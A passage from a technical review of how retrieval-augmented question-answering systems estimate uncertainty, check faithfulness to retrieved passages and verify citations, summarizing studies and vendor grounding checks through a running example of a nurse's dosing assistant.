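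The axioms assume that passages are true and don't conflict with one another. Axioms 3 and 4 then follow from the principle that a wrong answer should get a higher uncertainty score than a right one. The team justifies the other three by intuition.

Soudani and colleagues tested seven methods with two older 7-billion-parameter models, Llama 2 and Mistral, on 3,000 questions from each of three datasets. Two of the methods were predictive entropy, which averages the negative log probability of sampled answers, and semantic entropy, which also groups the answers by meaning. Two more added MARS to these, giving more weight to the tokens that matter most to the meaning. The other three, called EigV, ECC and Deg, use only the similarity between sampled answers.

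On average, all seven methods satisfied axioms 1 and 3 but violated axioms 2 and 4. For instance, when passages from a keyword search turned Llama 2's right answers on PopQA into wrong ones, its semantic entropy fell from 4.15 to 3.55. Results on axiom 5 were mixed. With Llama 2, predictive and semantic entropy violated it on all three datasets, their MARS versions satisfied it on one and two datasets respectively, and the three similarity methods satisfied it only on PopQA. With Mistral, every method satisfied it on PopQA but not on the other two datasets.

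Uncertainty fell whenever the prompt contained a passage, even an irrelevant one. EigV, a measure of uncertainty, is roughly a count of the different meanings among the model's sampled answers. For Mistral on PopQA, it was 4.18 without a passage and 1.08 with either an irrelevant passage or the right one.

Llama 2's results on PopQA suggest how this happens. With an irrelevant passage, average semantic entropy fell from 4.86 to 4.37 over all questions but rose from 3.90 to 4.32 on questions where the answer stayed the same. The overall fall must therefore come from questions where the passage changed the answer. On those questions, the model became more consistent after switching answers, even though the passage gave it no good reason to switch.

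In testing axioms 2 and 4, Soudani and colleagues counted a passage as contradicting an answer whenever the answer was wrong, but some retrieved passages may have supported the wrong answer. They repeated the tests with a model that compared the passage and the answer directly, and the same two axioms failed. The axioms also assume that retrieved passages are true, which matters more in practice. If the nurse's system retrieves a leaflet with an outdated dose, its confidence in that dose should rise under axiom 3.

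The team's remedy multiplies the uncertainty by a number between 0.2 and 1.2, which depends mostly on how well the passages support the new answer. Its best version raised the AUROC of semantic entropy for Llama 2 from 0.64 to 0.72 on PopQA and from 0.67 to 0.76 on Natural Questions, but the share of cases that satisfied axiom 2 didn't rise on either dataset. The AUROC gain seems to come mainly from adding a faithfulness check to the score.

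### When repeated answers share the same bad passages

Agreement among a model's samples is weak evidence that an answer is right when every sample depends on the same passages. Julka (2026), in *When Confidence Takes the Wrong Path*, calls this retrieval-state lock-in. One test question asks which pharaoh is honored by the temple in front of the Osireion, an ancient Egyptian monument. The right answer is Seti I, but the search led to Ramesses II, who has a temple next door, and the model gave his name in all five samples.

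The chance that a system gives answer r to question q is

p(r | q) = Σ p(r | q, c) p(c | q)

where the sum runs over every set of passages c that the search might return. If the search returns the same set c* every time, as an ordinary vector search does, only p(r | q, c*) is left. More samples give a better estimate of how the model answers from c*, but they provide no information about whether c* is any good. Five people who have read the same outdated timetable will agree on the wrong departure time.

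Julka had GPT-4o-mini answer 100 to 250 questions from each of six datasets, five times each, using two kinds of search. With vector search, all five answers agreed in 59% of the cases where the system was wrong. With search through a knowledge graph (a network of entities and their relations), they agreed in 42%. A gate based only on disagreement could therefore catch at most 41% of the errors with vector search and 58% with the graph. On one dataset, increasing the number of samples from five to 20 only reduced the share of vector-search errors with no disagreement from 79% to 68%.

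Bad passages don't explain all of these unanimous errors. The model may hold a false belief from training, or the benchmark's own answer may be debatable, so Julka treats the percentages as upper limits on lock-in. Disagreement between samples was still the most consistent way to rank errors in ordinary runs, ahead of checks on the passages or the graph, but the system may be wrong even when the samples agree.

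In a stress test, Julka turned off the graph system's fallback to vector search, along with several other features. On clinical questions, disagreement then had an AUROC of 0.233, so wrong answers were usually more consistent than right ones. All 48 unanimous errors occurred when the search returned nothing and the model answered from memory. A program can catch those cases by checking for an empty result. The model's stated confidence worked well on the clinical questions, with an AUROC of 0.89, but was close to guessing on questions that combine several facts.

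Julka's proposed gate accepts an answer only if the samples largely agree, the passages don't contradict the answer on balance, and the graph connects the answer to the question. It accepted 86 of 1,117 answers, and 91.9% of those were right. Across all answers, 69.7% were right, but this is too low a baseline because 48 of the 86 came from the clinical dataset, where the system was right about 95% of the time. A random choice of 86 answers with the same mix of datasets would have been about 81% right. The gate's selection therefore contained 7 errors instead of about 16, but the gate withheld 92% of all answers.

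### Testing each signal separately

Developers often combine several plausible signals without measuring what each contributes. Kamthan (2026), in *AB-RAG*, did measure them, and two of the three turned out to be poor. AB-RAG writes an answer from five passages, computes a confidence score, and retrieves five more passages if the score is below 0.6, for up to three rounds. The published formula is

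confidence = 0.7 × certainty + 0.05 × evidence match + 0.25 × score spread

Certainty is the mean token probability or, when token probabilities aren't available, the share of three samples that give the most common answer. Evidence match is the cosine similarity between the answer and the passages, rescaled from 0 to 1. Score spread is the variance of the reranker's scores for the passages. The table shows each signal's AUROC for predicting whether the answer is correct.

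| Signal | Qwen 1.5B on HotpotQA | Llama 3.2 3B on HotpotQA | Claude Haiku on HotpotQA | Claude Haiku on TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty | 0.607 | 0.651 | 0.769 | 0.776 |
| Evidence match | 0.517 | 0.568 | 0.353 | 0.374 |
| Score spread | 0.429 | 0.550 | 0.572 | 0.594 |

Kamthan attributes the failure of evidence match to comparing answers of a few words with long passages. This could explain an AUROC near 0.5, but not one of 0.353. The study's marking might explain the lower figure, because it counted an answer as correct only if it matched the reference exactly. For example, "Wichita, Kansas" was marked wrong when the reference was "Wichita". Claude often added such details, which could make an answer more similar to the passage but also cause it to be marked wrong.

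The first version of AB-RAG subtracted the score spread, on the theory that a wide spread meant an unsure search. Used that way, the spread had an AUROC of 0.427 for Claude on HotpotQA. Kamthan reversed the sign, which gave 0.573, and now interprets a wide spread as evidence that the reranker has separated good passages from bad ones. But the reversed signal's AUROC is below 0.5 for Qwen, and Tian and colleagues also found that the right sign for a spread measure depends on the search method, so developers have to check the direction on their own system.

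In the main result, Claude got 57.6% of 139 high-confidence TriviaQA answers right and none of 61 low-confidence ones. The real gap is probably smaller, again because of exact matching. If Claude words a correct answer differently each time, its samples may appear to disagree, and the extra words also make the answer count as wrong.

The combined score had a lower AUROC than certainty alone in all four tests, for example 0.682 against 0.769 for Claude on HotpotQA. The published weights may not explain this, because they can't have produced all of the study's results. They limit confidence to about 0.81, yet the study reports that some answers passed a cutoff of 0.90. With those weights and three samples, an answer reaches 0.6 only if all three samples agree, so the other two signals never affect the decision.

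### Learning which passages help a particular model

Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Retrieval Augmented Question Answering*, predict whether the model will be right before it writes anything. To create training data, they give the answering model one passage at a time and score the passage's utility:

utility = (a + e) / 2

Here a is 1 if the model's answer is correct and 0 if not, and e measures from 0 to 1 how well the passage supports that answer. A small model with 110 million parameters then learns to predict utility from the question and passage alone. For each new question, it scores each of the five retrieved passages, and the highest score serves as the confidence for the whole set.

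Two passages are relevant to the question of who sings "Does He Love Me" with Reba, but only the first is useful. It names Linda Davis as Reba McEntire's duet partner, and the predictor scores it 2.77 (raw scores aren't limited to the range from 0 to 1). The second describes the song's video without naming Davis and leads the model to answer "Patti LaBelle". The predictor scores it −0.10.

The table shows the average AUROC for detecting wrong answers on six datasets of short factual questions. Semantic entropy used ten samples, and p(true) also used 20 worked examples in the prompt.

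| Answering model | Perplexity | Semantic entropy | p(true) | Passage utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.79 |

When Gemma 2 27B answered only the 80% of questions with the highest predicted utility, its accuracy rose from 65% to 74%. Out of 100 questions, it would answer 80 and get about 21 wrong, compared with 28 if those 80 were chosen at random.

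Passage utility led by the most on questions about things that don't exist, with an AUROC of 0.78 to 0.81 against 0.60 to 0.68 for p(true). The models answered these questions confidently and then failed to identify their answers as wrong. On TriviaQA, where the search usually finds the answer, p(true) did about as well as passage utility for Gemma 2 27B and Mistral, and clearly better for Llama (0.88 against 0.82).

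Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata trained a separate predictor for each answering model and dataset, using at least about 2,500 questions each. The predictors perform worse on unfamiliar kinds of questions. Taking the highest passage score also makes little sense when an answer requires two passages that are useless separately. On HotpotQA, which contains many such questions, passage utility still had an AUROC of 0.74 to 0.78, while p(true) had 0.75 to 0.81. In 48 of 100 cases they inspected, the model could answer from only one of the passages it supposedly needed.

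### Do answer signals beat retrieval signals?

The broadest comparison comes from research on a slightly different decision, whether to use the retrieved passages at all. Dado, Carmel and Kurland (2026), in *Predicting the Benefit of Retrieval Augmentation in Open-Domain Question Answering*, define the gain from retrieval as

gain = log( (quality with passages + ε) / (quality without passages + ε) )

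where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The gain is negative when passages make the answer worse, which happened on more than 30% of HotpotQA questions. Huly and colleagues had introduced this kind of measure for text completion, where, by Dado and colleagues' account, signals from retrieval and from generation both had substantial predictive power. For question answering, the retrieval scores did poorly.

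Dado and colleagues tested two answering models, two search methods and three datasets, with 3,600 test questions from each dataset. The table gives the correlation between predicted and actual gain for each of the 12 combinations. Answer quality is measured by whether the reference answer implies the model's answer, which tracks correctness best of their three quality measures.

| What the predictor uses | Trained to predict gain? | Correlation |
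|---|---|---|
| How rare the question's words are | No | −0.04 to 0.12 |
| Spread of the retrieval scores (NQC) | No | 0.02 to 0.20 |
| Change in token-level uncertainty when passages are added | No | 0.13 to 0.43 |
| Question and passages | Yes | 0.24 to 0.48 |
| Model's internal state before it answers | Yes | 0.39 to 0.54 |
| Question, passages, and answers with and without them | Yes | 0.45 to 0.70 |

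Among the untrained predictors, the answer signal beats the retrieval scores, and among the trained ones, predictors that read the answers beat those that don't. But the trained predictor that reads only the question and passages beat the untrained uncertainty signal in all 12 combinations. Training on the right outcome can therefore matter more than whether a signal comes from the answer or from retrieval. This training requires a lot of data, though, as each predictor learned from 24,000 questions of the same kind as the test questions.

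The predictor based on the model's internal state is a practical compromise. It needs two passes through the model, one with the passages and one without, but no generated text, while the best predictor needs two complete answers before the system can choose between them. Dado and colleagues report that using retrieval only when they predicted a gain gave better answers than using it every time.

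An answer signal is usually the better choice for a developer with no labeled data. Token probabilities are a reasonable start for short answers if the service provides them, while p(true) is often more accurate but takes more compute. For long answers, where a few unlikely words can dominate the score, the Capital One results suggest using internal activations if the developer has the model's weights and enough labels.

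The advantage shrinks or reverses when the documents don't contain the answer or when they support a wrong one. The model may then answer confidently and give the same wrong answer each time it is asked. A trained predictor that reads the passages does better on questions with no answer, and Joren and colleagues found that adding a sufficiency rating to the model's confidence can also help. None of these studies tested a passage that is clear, on topic and out of date. With the nurse's old leaflet, the token probabilities would probably be high and the sampled answers would probably all agree, and nothing obvious would lead a utility predictor to score the passage low.

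## Do faithfulness checks pick out correct answers?

A faithfulness check compares the model's finished answer with the retrieved passages, and the system withholds the answer if the passages don't support it well enough. The check doesn't depend on how confident the model is. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell such checks.

A faithfulness check is useful as a gate only if it detects unfaithful answers and if faithful answers are usually correct. Checks based on similarity take little compute but often miss unfaithful answers. Language-model judges do much better, though one missed a third of them. Faithful answers are usually correct, but in a study of memory systems for AI agents, 6% to 11% of the answers that passed a strict check were wrong, and the check also rejected many correct answers.

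### How a check works

The check usually begins by splitting the answer into claims. Suppose the nurse's system answers, "A six-year-old can take up to 1,000 mg a day. Divide this into four doses. Give each dose with food." If each sentence counts as one claim, the answer contains three. A language model can also split a long sentence into several claims.

A faithfulness check covers only the claims it extracts. *Precision Is Not Faithfulness* (Santillana, 2026) scored explanations of Formula 1 race strategy with a check that extracts certain types of claim, such as the lap of a pit stop or a finishing position. One model's answer named a driver and mentioned a title fight, neither of which appeared in its data, but it still got a perfect score because the check didn't extract those claims.

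Next, the check compares each claim with the passages. Embedding similarity takes the least compute, but as in search, it barely distinguishes "up to 1,000 mg" from "up to 2,000 mg" because their vectors are very similar. An entailment model reads a claim and a passage together and estimates whether the passage implies the claim, contradicts it or does neither. Microsoft said in 2024 that it had fine-tuned a language model on this task for its own check. A developer can also use a judge, a general language model prompted to assess whether the passages support the answer. A judge can read the whole answer without splitting it into claims.

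The check then combines the results into one score. Suppose an entailment model gives the three sentences about the dose 0.98, 0.95 and 0.10. The third score is low because the leaflet doesn't mention food. The mean is 0.68, so a cutoff of 0.6 lets the answer through. If the check uses the lowest score instead, the same cutoff blocks the answer.

The formula also determines whether several passages can support a claim together. One common version is

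support = minⱼ maxᵢ P(passage i entails sentence j)

The maximum scores each sentence by the passage that supports it best, and the minimum scores the whole answer by its weakest sentence. Suppose one passage gives a daily limit of 50 mg per kilogram and another gives the child's weight as 20 kg. Together they support the claim of 1,000 mg a day, but neither does alone, so the formula gives a correct, well-supported answer a low score.

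### What the vendors' thresholds mean

Amazon's check gives each answer a grounding score, for whether it follows from the source, and a relevance score, for whether it addresses the question. The relevance score is meant to catch answers that can be faithful but useless, such as "The capital of the UK is London" in reply to a question about Japan. According to AWS's *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses*, the developer sets a cutoff from 0 to 0.99 for each score, and the service can block any answer that scores below either cutoff.

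AWS calls 0.7 a reasonable starting point for conversational and reasoning uses of its Standard tier. It defines the cutoff only as the minimum score an answer needs, so 0.7 doesn't mean a 70% chance of being right or that the source supports 70% of the claims. The same answer can get different scores in the two tiers, since the Classic tier gives lower scores to even reasonable inferences. AWS therefore tells developers who change tiers to retest their cutoffs on their own data. Developers can change tiers by accident, because an update that leaves out the tier setting resets the check to Classic and applies the old cutoff to scores on a different scale.

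Google Cloud's *Check grounding with RAG* describes a check that treats each sentence as one claim and returns a score from 0 to 1, which loosely approximates the share of claims that the supplied texts support. In one example, an answer correctly names the director of *Titanic* in one sentence, wrongly puts Brad Pitt in the cast in the next, and scores 0.54. By the same logic, a ten-sentence answer with one false sentence would score about 0.9 and pass most cutoffs, even if the false sentence gave a drug's dose.

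Google's default threshold of 0.6 controls how strongly a passage must support a claim before the service cites it, and isn't a cutoff for the answer. Raising it produces fewer but stronger citations. An answer with a high support score can still have a wrong citation. In another of Google's examples, the answer scores 0.99, but a passage is cited for the film's 1997 release when the only year it mentions is 1912. A different passage gives the release date, so the answer is faithful despite the wrong citation.

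Microsoft's main check returns a verdict of grounded or ungrounded. According to Microsoft's *Groundedness detection*, the check has separate settings for medical and general text and works best in English. It also returns the proportion of the text that is ungrounded, as Microsoft's *Quickstart* explains. This proportion does not measure the service's confidence in its verdict. For testing RAG systems, Microsoft also offers an evaluator that rates groundedness from 1 to 5 and by default passes any answer rated 3 or higher.

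A developer who switches between these services therefore can't keep the same threshold. None of the thresholds is a probability that the answer is correct, so the developer has to measure how many right and wrong answers each one lets through.

### Do the checks detect unfaithful answers?

*The Semantic Illusion* (Sinha, 2025) tested a score that averages three signals: the embedding similarity between the answer and the closest document, the entailment formula above, and the share of the answer's words that have no similar word in the documents. For each dataset, the paper used a conformal method to set a cutoff that should catch 95% of unfaithful answers, then counted how many faithful answers the cutoff also flagged.

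| Dataset | Unfaithful answers come from | Unfaithful answers caught | Faithful answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Answers swapped between questions | 95.8% | 0% |
| WikiBio | Biographies by GPT-3 | 96.5% | 50.0% |
| RAGTruth | Several models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2 | 94.5% | 87.7% |
| HaluEval | ChatGPT | 94.5% | 100% |

(Sinha calls the share of unfaithful answers caught "coverage", which has nothing to do with the share of questions a system answers.)

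Flagging 94.5% of answers at random would also catch 94.5% of the unfaithful ones and flag 94.5% of the faithful ones. The score was therefore only slightly better than random on RAGTruth and worse than random on HaluEval, where every answer that passed was unfaithful.

Swapped answers are easy to catch because they are about a different subject. A language model's wrong answers usually stay on the subject and keep much of the source's wording, so they remain close to the passage. A developer who tested this score only on swapped answers would think it was perfect.

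Sinha also tested other methods on HaluEval. OpenAI's large embedding model flagged every faithful answer, and a reranker flagged 99%. A pair of entailment models flagged 57% of the faithful answers while catching 93% of the unfaithful ones. GPT-4o-mini, acting as a judge, flagged only 7% of the faithful answers but also caught fewer of the unfaithful ones (67%). Sinha estimates that his combined score, set to catch the same 67%, would still flag about 78% of faithful answers, so the lower catch rate doesn't explain the judge's advantage.

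The next table applies these rates to 1,000 answers, of which 100 are unfaithful.

| Check | Unfaithful answers shown | Faithful answers blocked | All answers shown | Unfaithful share of answers shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 0 | 1,000 | 10% |
| Combined score, HaluEval rates | 5 | 900 | 5 | 100% |
| Combined score, RAGTruth rates | 6 | 789 | 116 | 5% |
| Two entailment models, HaluEval rates | 7 | 513 | 394 | 2% |
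| GPT-4o-mini judge, HaluEval rates | 33 | 63 | 870 | 4% |

The judge is the only check that passes enough answers to keep most of the product working. Answers that pass the two entailment models are the least likely to be wrong, so those models might suit a pharmacy that can send the other 606 answers to a person. The combined score is useless on both datasets.

These figures are imprecise because some of Sinha's samples were small. The RAGTruth result comes from 65 faithful answers, so the true rate could be anywhere from 77% to 95%. WikiBio contains only about 19 faithful texts, so its 50% is a very rough estimate. Sinha tested the judge on 200 HaluEval examples, so its 67% is uncertain by about nine points either way. His appendix also gives the judge's false-alarm rate as 11% instead of 7%. But the gap between the judge and the similarity scores on HaluEval is far too large for sampling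 error to explain.

His measurements are more convincing than his explanation. By his own averages, unfaithful answers score as more suspicious than faithful ones on both datasets, with 0.162 against 0.066 on WikiBio and 0.332 against 0.302 on HaluEval. Yet he claims that the score points in opposite directions on the two, and argues that better-trained models make mistakes that similarity can't detect. The gap is much smaller on HaluEval, so ChatGPT's mistakes may well be subtler than GPT-3's, but the datasets also differ in other ways.

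Sinha's results also don't show that all small checking models fail. *MuninAI* (Fischer, Meiler and Elgeti, 2026) tested MiniCheck, a model with under a billion parameters that decides whether a passage supports a statement. On 120 responses from RAGTruth, MiniCheck had an AUROC of 0.950 for question answering, whereas Sinha's combined score flagged 85% of the faithful answers in RAGTruth's question-answering part. MiniCheck did much worse on RAGTruth's other two tasks, with AUROCs of 0.708 for summarizing and 0.723 for turning data into text. These AUROCs are imprecise because the 120 responses were split among three tasks, but they suggest that a small model built to check support can work where general similarity doesn't. Good results on one source may still not carry over to another, as happened with *RAGScope*'s trained combination of signals.

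Shelf, which sells knowledge-management software, tested Microsoft's service for a blog post on a mix of real answers and ones Shelf labels "permuted". The service flagged only 35% of the permuted answers, and 27% of its flags were wrong. This is weak evidence, since Shelf has a commercial interest and the post is undated. But a buyer could run a similar test in a day or two, preferably on real mistakes from their own system.

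### Faithful answers that are wrong

Even a perfect check would only establish that an answer agrees with the retrieved passages. Microsoft's service has an optional feature that rewrites ungrounded text to match the source. In one of Microsoft's examples, a user asks for the current interest rate and the model answers 5%, but the source gives 4.5% as of July 2024. The service changes the answer to 4.5% and drops the date. If the rate had since risen to 5%, this would replace a right answer with a wrong one. Microsoft advises developers to keep their sources accurate and up to date.

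The source can also be the wrong document. Fischer and colleagues describe a model that needs a paper's identifier and invents a plausible one, which happens to belong to a different, real paper. The system reads that paper and quotes it accurately, so no check flags an error. The nurse's system could likewise quote accurately from the wrong drug's leaflet.

In *From Relevant Memories to Sufficient Evidence*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured how often faithful answers are wrong. They tested four memory systems, which search records of long conversations so that an AI agent can answer questions about them. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the answers, and a separate run of the same model checked each factual claim in 240 answers per system against the original conversations. An answer counts as fully grounded only if the conversations support every checkable claim.

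The first three rows of the table come from the study, and the published rates imply the rest. The last two rows assume that the benchmark counts declining to answer as wrong. All numbers except the percentages are per 100 questions.

| | NEMORI | SimpleMem | MemR³ | QEMem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions declined | 7.1 | 5.8 | 4.3 | 0.7 |
| Fully grounded answers | 62.2 | 82.3 | 66.4 | 77.7 |
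| Grounded and correct | 55.4 | 73.6 | 58.9 | 73.2 |
| Grounded but wrong | 6.8 | 8.7 | 7.5 | 4.5 |
| Wrong share of grounded answers | 10.9% | 10.6% | 11.3% | 5.8% |
| Right answers that weren't fully grounded | 23.6 | 8.2 | 21.1 | 17.9 |
| Wrong answers in a random selection of the same size | 9.3 | 10.9 | 10.9 | 6.4 |

A gate that showed only fully grounded answers would withhold 8 to 24 right answers per 100 questions and still let through 4.5 to 8.7 wrong ones, only about two to three fewer than a gate that chose the same number of answers at random. Faithfulness predicts correctness only weakly in this test. Huang and colleagues found a similarly weak link with the off-the-shelf check they tried at Capital One.

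An answer can be wrong even if the record supports every claim in it. Li and colleagues give the example of an answer that leaves out some of the items the question asked for. If someone asks which cities a friend visited and the answer names two of the three, each claim is true but the answer is incomplete.

Some of the errors may also be the judge's. Li and colleagues inspected 29 disputed judgments by hand and found that 9 were wrong. Changing the order of the evidence changed 5 of 40 verdicts. The difference between 6% and 11% could easily be due to chance or to such mistakes, so it doesn't reliably rank the systems.

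The study is probably too optimistic for most products, though. Its judge was given the conversation turns that the benchmark's creators had marked as evidence, even if the memory system hadn't retrieved them, while a live check has only what the search found. The conversations also define the right answers in this benchmark, so an answer can't be wrong because its source is out of date, as it could be with a hospital's leaflets. Any such errors would add to the 6% to 11%.

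### Right answers that fail the check

A model can also answer correctly when no passage supports its answer, or when the check misses the support. Fischer and colleagues built MuninAI, a research assistant that searches a group's own collection of papers, reads the promising ones in full and can also search the web. They tested it on 199 multiple-choice questions about biology papers and used MiniCheck to compare each claim with the retrieved passages.

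| | Qwen3.6 | Qwen3.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 86.9% | 87.4% |
| Average share of an answer's claims with support | 62.7% | 54.0% |
| Answers with support for every claim | 20% | 12% |

With Qwen3.8, 87% of answers were correct, but only 12% passed the strictest check, which required support for every claim. Using that check as a gate would have withheld at least 75 correct answers per 100 questions, and at least 67 with Qwen3.6. The two models were equally accurate, but their average support differed by almost nine points, so a developer couldn't use faithfulness alone to compare their accuracy.

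MiniCheck compares each claim with one passage at a time, so a claim that needs two passages gets no credit. Fischer and colleagues therefore treat all these figures as lower bounds. They say that the unsupported claims typically combine several passages, and that the system never falsely cited a paper from the collection when asked about papers that don't exist. But a system can cite only real papers and still make claims that those papers don't support. Nobody has measured how many of the unsupported claims combine passages correctly and how many are invented.

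Some of the right answers may also come from the models' memory or from lucky guesses. Without any passages, the two models got 34% and 39% of the questions right. Whether a gate should block such answers depends on why the users want sources. A researcher who needs to cite a value can't use one without a source, even if it's right. Someone who asks a help desk how to restart a printer probably doesn't care whether the answer has a source.

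A check can also reject good answers because of a bug. In an earlier version of this test, the logs left out some of the passages the model had read. MiniCheck couldn't find support in passages it never received, so the full system seemed no more faithful than plain RAG. Three separate runs with two models gave the same false result because their logs all had the same gap. With complete logs, the full system's average share of supported claims was about twice that of plain RAG. A developer has to confirm that the check receives exactly the passages the model received.

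Answers still need to be checked even when the model is required to quote its source. The part of MuninAI that reads papers has to quote the exact sentence behind each answer or report that it found nothing. In about 9% of the answers it gave, it quoted a real sentence but misinterpreted it. A program that only checked whether the quotation appeared in the paper would have passed all of these.

### Why these scores reward saying little

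Faithfulness scores measure the share of an answer's claims that the passages support. They don't count what the answer leaves out. An answer with one supported claim scores 1.0, while one with nine supported claims and one unsupported claim scores 0.9. If the nurse asks which medicines are unsafe to combine with a drug, and the leaflet lists ten, an answer that names only one gets a perfect score.

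Measuring what an answer leaves out requires a complete list of what it should contain. Santillana used Formula 1 because timing data makes such a list possible. For each strategic decision, a program derives the relevant facts, such as when each driver stopped and which tires they chose. Santillana could therefore measure precision, the share of a model's claims that the data supports, and recall, the share of the relevant facts that the model stated. (He also calls recall "coverage", another use of that word.) The combined score is their harmonic mean, which is low if either one is low:

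combined = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The table shows three of the six leading models he tested in Portuguese.

| Model | Precision | Recall | Combined | Claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| grok-4.3 | 0.887 | 0.462 | 0.608 | 4.3 |
| gpt-5.5 | 0.886 | 0.511 | 0.648 | 5.4 |
| claude-sonnet-4-6 | 0.815 | 0.844 | 0.829 | 11.7 |

Grok had the highest precision of the six and the lowest combined score. Santillana makes this his main result, but Grok's lead in precision was only 0.001, and the pattern doesn't hold in the other languages, where Grok's combined score ranked first in English and second in Spanish. The result for Claude is better supported. It had the lowest precision and the highest combined score in both Spanish and Portuguese, because it stated many more of the relevant facts.

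The combined score isn't necessarily the right goal for a safety gate either. In Portuguese, Claude averaged 11.7 claims per answer with a precision of 0.815, so about two claims per answer were unsupported, while Grok made about one unsupported claim for every two answers. A race fan might still prefer Claude's fuller account, but a nurse could be harmed by either an invented fact or a missing one, and the combined score doesn't show which kind of error the system makes.

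Santillana also asked the models to state every fact the data supported. Average recall in English fell from 0.60 to 0.47, and Grok's fell from 0.84 to 0.27. He concludes that better prompting won't fix the omissions. But it's odd that asking for every fact would lower recall, and the drop may be a measurement problem. Failed calls to the model that extracts claims had sometimes counted as zeros in his runs, which reversed a ranking until he rescored the answers. The scores also agreed only moderately with an independent language-model judge (correlation 0.55), and no human checked them.

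But the basic effect follows from arithmetic, so it doesn't depend on these experiments. If the passages support each claim with probability p, and the claims are independent, then the chance that they support all n claims in an answer is pⁿ. This explains most of the differences in faithfulness between the memory systems that Li and colleagues tested. MemR³ made 5.75 claims per answer and 92.5% of its claims had support, so about 64% of its answers should be fully grounded. SimpleMem's claims had support almost equally often (93.3%), but it made only 2.38 per answer, so about 85% of its answers should be fully grounded. The measured rates were 66.4% for MemR³ and 82.3% for SimpleMem.

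A gate that requires support for every claim therefore blocks long answers more often than short ones. The easiest way for a developer to make the system pass more often is to shorten its answers, whether or not the missing parts mattered. Judging only the claims that answer the question reduces this effect. When Li and colleagues left supporting explanations out of the evaluation, the gap between the most and least grounded systems shrank from 20 points to 6.5.

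For testing, Microsoft pairs its groundedness evaluator with a completeness evaluator, which looks for critical information missing from the answer. This second evaluator needs an expected answer to compare with. A developer can write expected answers for a few hundred test questions, but a live gate has none for the question a nurse has just typed.

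## Does a verified citation show that a claim is true?

Citations let readers check an answer. A developer can also check them automatically and withhold any claim whose citation fails. A citation check tests the source that the reader will open, whereas a faithfulness check accepts support from any retrieved passage.

A citation may be called "verified" after passing any of four increasingly strict tests. Suppose the nurse's system gives a maximum dose of 1,000 mg a day for a six-year-old and cites a leaflet.

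| Test | Question | Automated? |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | Is there such a leaflet? | Routinely, with a short program |
| Support | Does the leaflet give 1,000 mg for a six-year-old? | Often, with a language model as the judge, but judges disagree |
| Use | Did the model get the dose from the leaflet? | Only in experiments |
| Truth | Is the leaflet right, up to date and applicable to this child? | Hardly at all |

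Research systems in 2026 rarely invent a source, but they often cite a real one that doesn't support the claim. If a citation passes checks for both problems, the reader will probably find the claim in the source, but the source may still be wrong.

### Does the source exist?

In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested about 23,000 links from ten commercial systems. They counted a link as broken if it returned an error or didn't connect, unless the site was probably blocking bots. They then looked up each broken link in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of the web, and counted it as invented if the archive had never saved the page. The table shows five of the ten systems.

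| System | Links per query | Broken | Invented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 113.1 | 18.5% | 13.3% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 41.2 | 10.1% | 3.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 17.4 | 8.5% | 3.2% |
| GPT-4o with search | 3.9 | 8.8% | 8.8% |
| GPT-4.1 with search | 3.4 | 5.4% | 5.4% |

Deep research tools run many searches and write a long report. The two tools in this study invented 10.7% of their combined links, compared with 4.8% for models with ordinary search. But almost three quarters of the deep research links came from Gemini, and OpenAI's tool invented a smaller share of its links than the average for models with ordinary search.

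The archive had no copy of any broken link from GPT-4o or GPT-4.1, which suggests that these models made up plausible addresses instead of copying them from search results. Rao and colleagues call their rates of invented links lower bounds, but the rates could also be too high, because a real page that the archive never saved counts as invented.

Rao and colleagues wrote an 83-line Python program that checks whether cited pages exist, and let three models use it while answering 435 questions. The share of broken links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The program couldn't classify another 10% to 20% of links because of paywalls, timeouts and blocks on bots. In a sample of these, 11% were dead, which would add one or two percentage points to the final rates. The model also has to act on the results, and GPT-5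 nano, a smaller model, kept proposing links that the program had already flagged.

Newer research agents can extract inaccurate data from real papers, even though they may hardly need a check for invented citations. In *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature* (2026), seven agents looked for papers from before 2005 on how a heart protein binds calcium. Five of them, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, invented no citations in five runs each, but only 37.1% of the data extracted by GPT-5.5 and 39.9% of the data extracted by Opus 4.8 was accurate.

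### Does the source support the claim?

Jeong (2026), in *OpenBioRQ*, found a similar contrast on a larger scale. Three open models, GLM-5.1, Qwen3.6 and DeepSeek-V4, searched medical databases to answer biomedical questions that researchers haven't yet settled. Only about 35 of their 4,863 citations, or 0.7%, pointed to no existing source. A language-model judge then compared 4,649 of the real citations with the claims they were attached to, and classified 15.9% as not supporting them.

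A claim can be true even when the cited paper does not support it. In one case, a model stated that a COVID-19 vaccine was about 91% effective and gave the identifier of a real paper. The figure was roughly right and the answer named the right trial, but the identifier belonged to an eye study that never mentions a vaccine.

The judge read only each paper's title and abstract, so it could have missed support in the body of the paper. This doesn't seem to have mattered much, because a check of 149 citations against the full text gave a rate of 16.1%. The choice of judge mattered more. A model from a different family put the overall rate at 10.6%, and in a small check, people without medical expertise also flagged fewer citations than the main judge. Medical experts have not yet reviewed the verdicts.

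The 15.9% also leaves out citations that support only part of a claim. The main judge put 46.7% of citations in that group and found full support in 37.4%. If an answer gives a dose and its age range, but the source confirms only the dose, the nurse may still be misled.

Jeong also had a language model write reference answers, but about 74% of the citations in those answers didn't support the claims, so he didn't score the models against them. A developer who builds a test set from model-written answers could mark correct citations as wrong.

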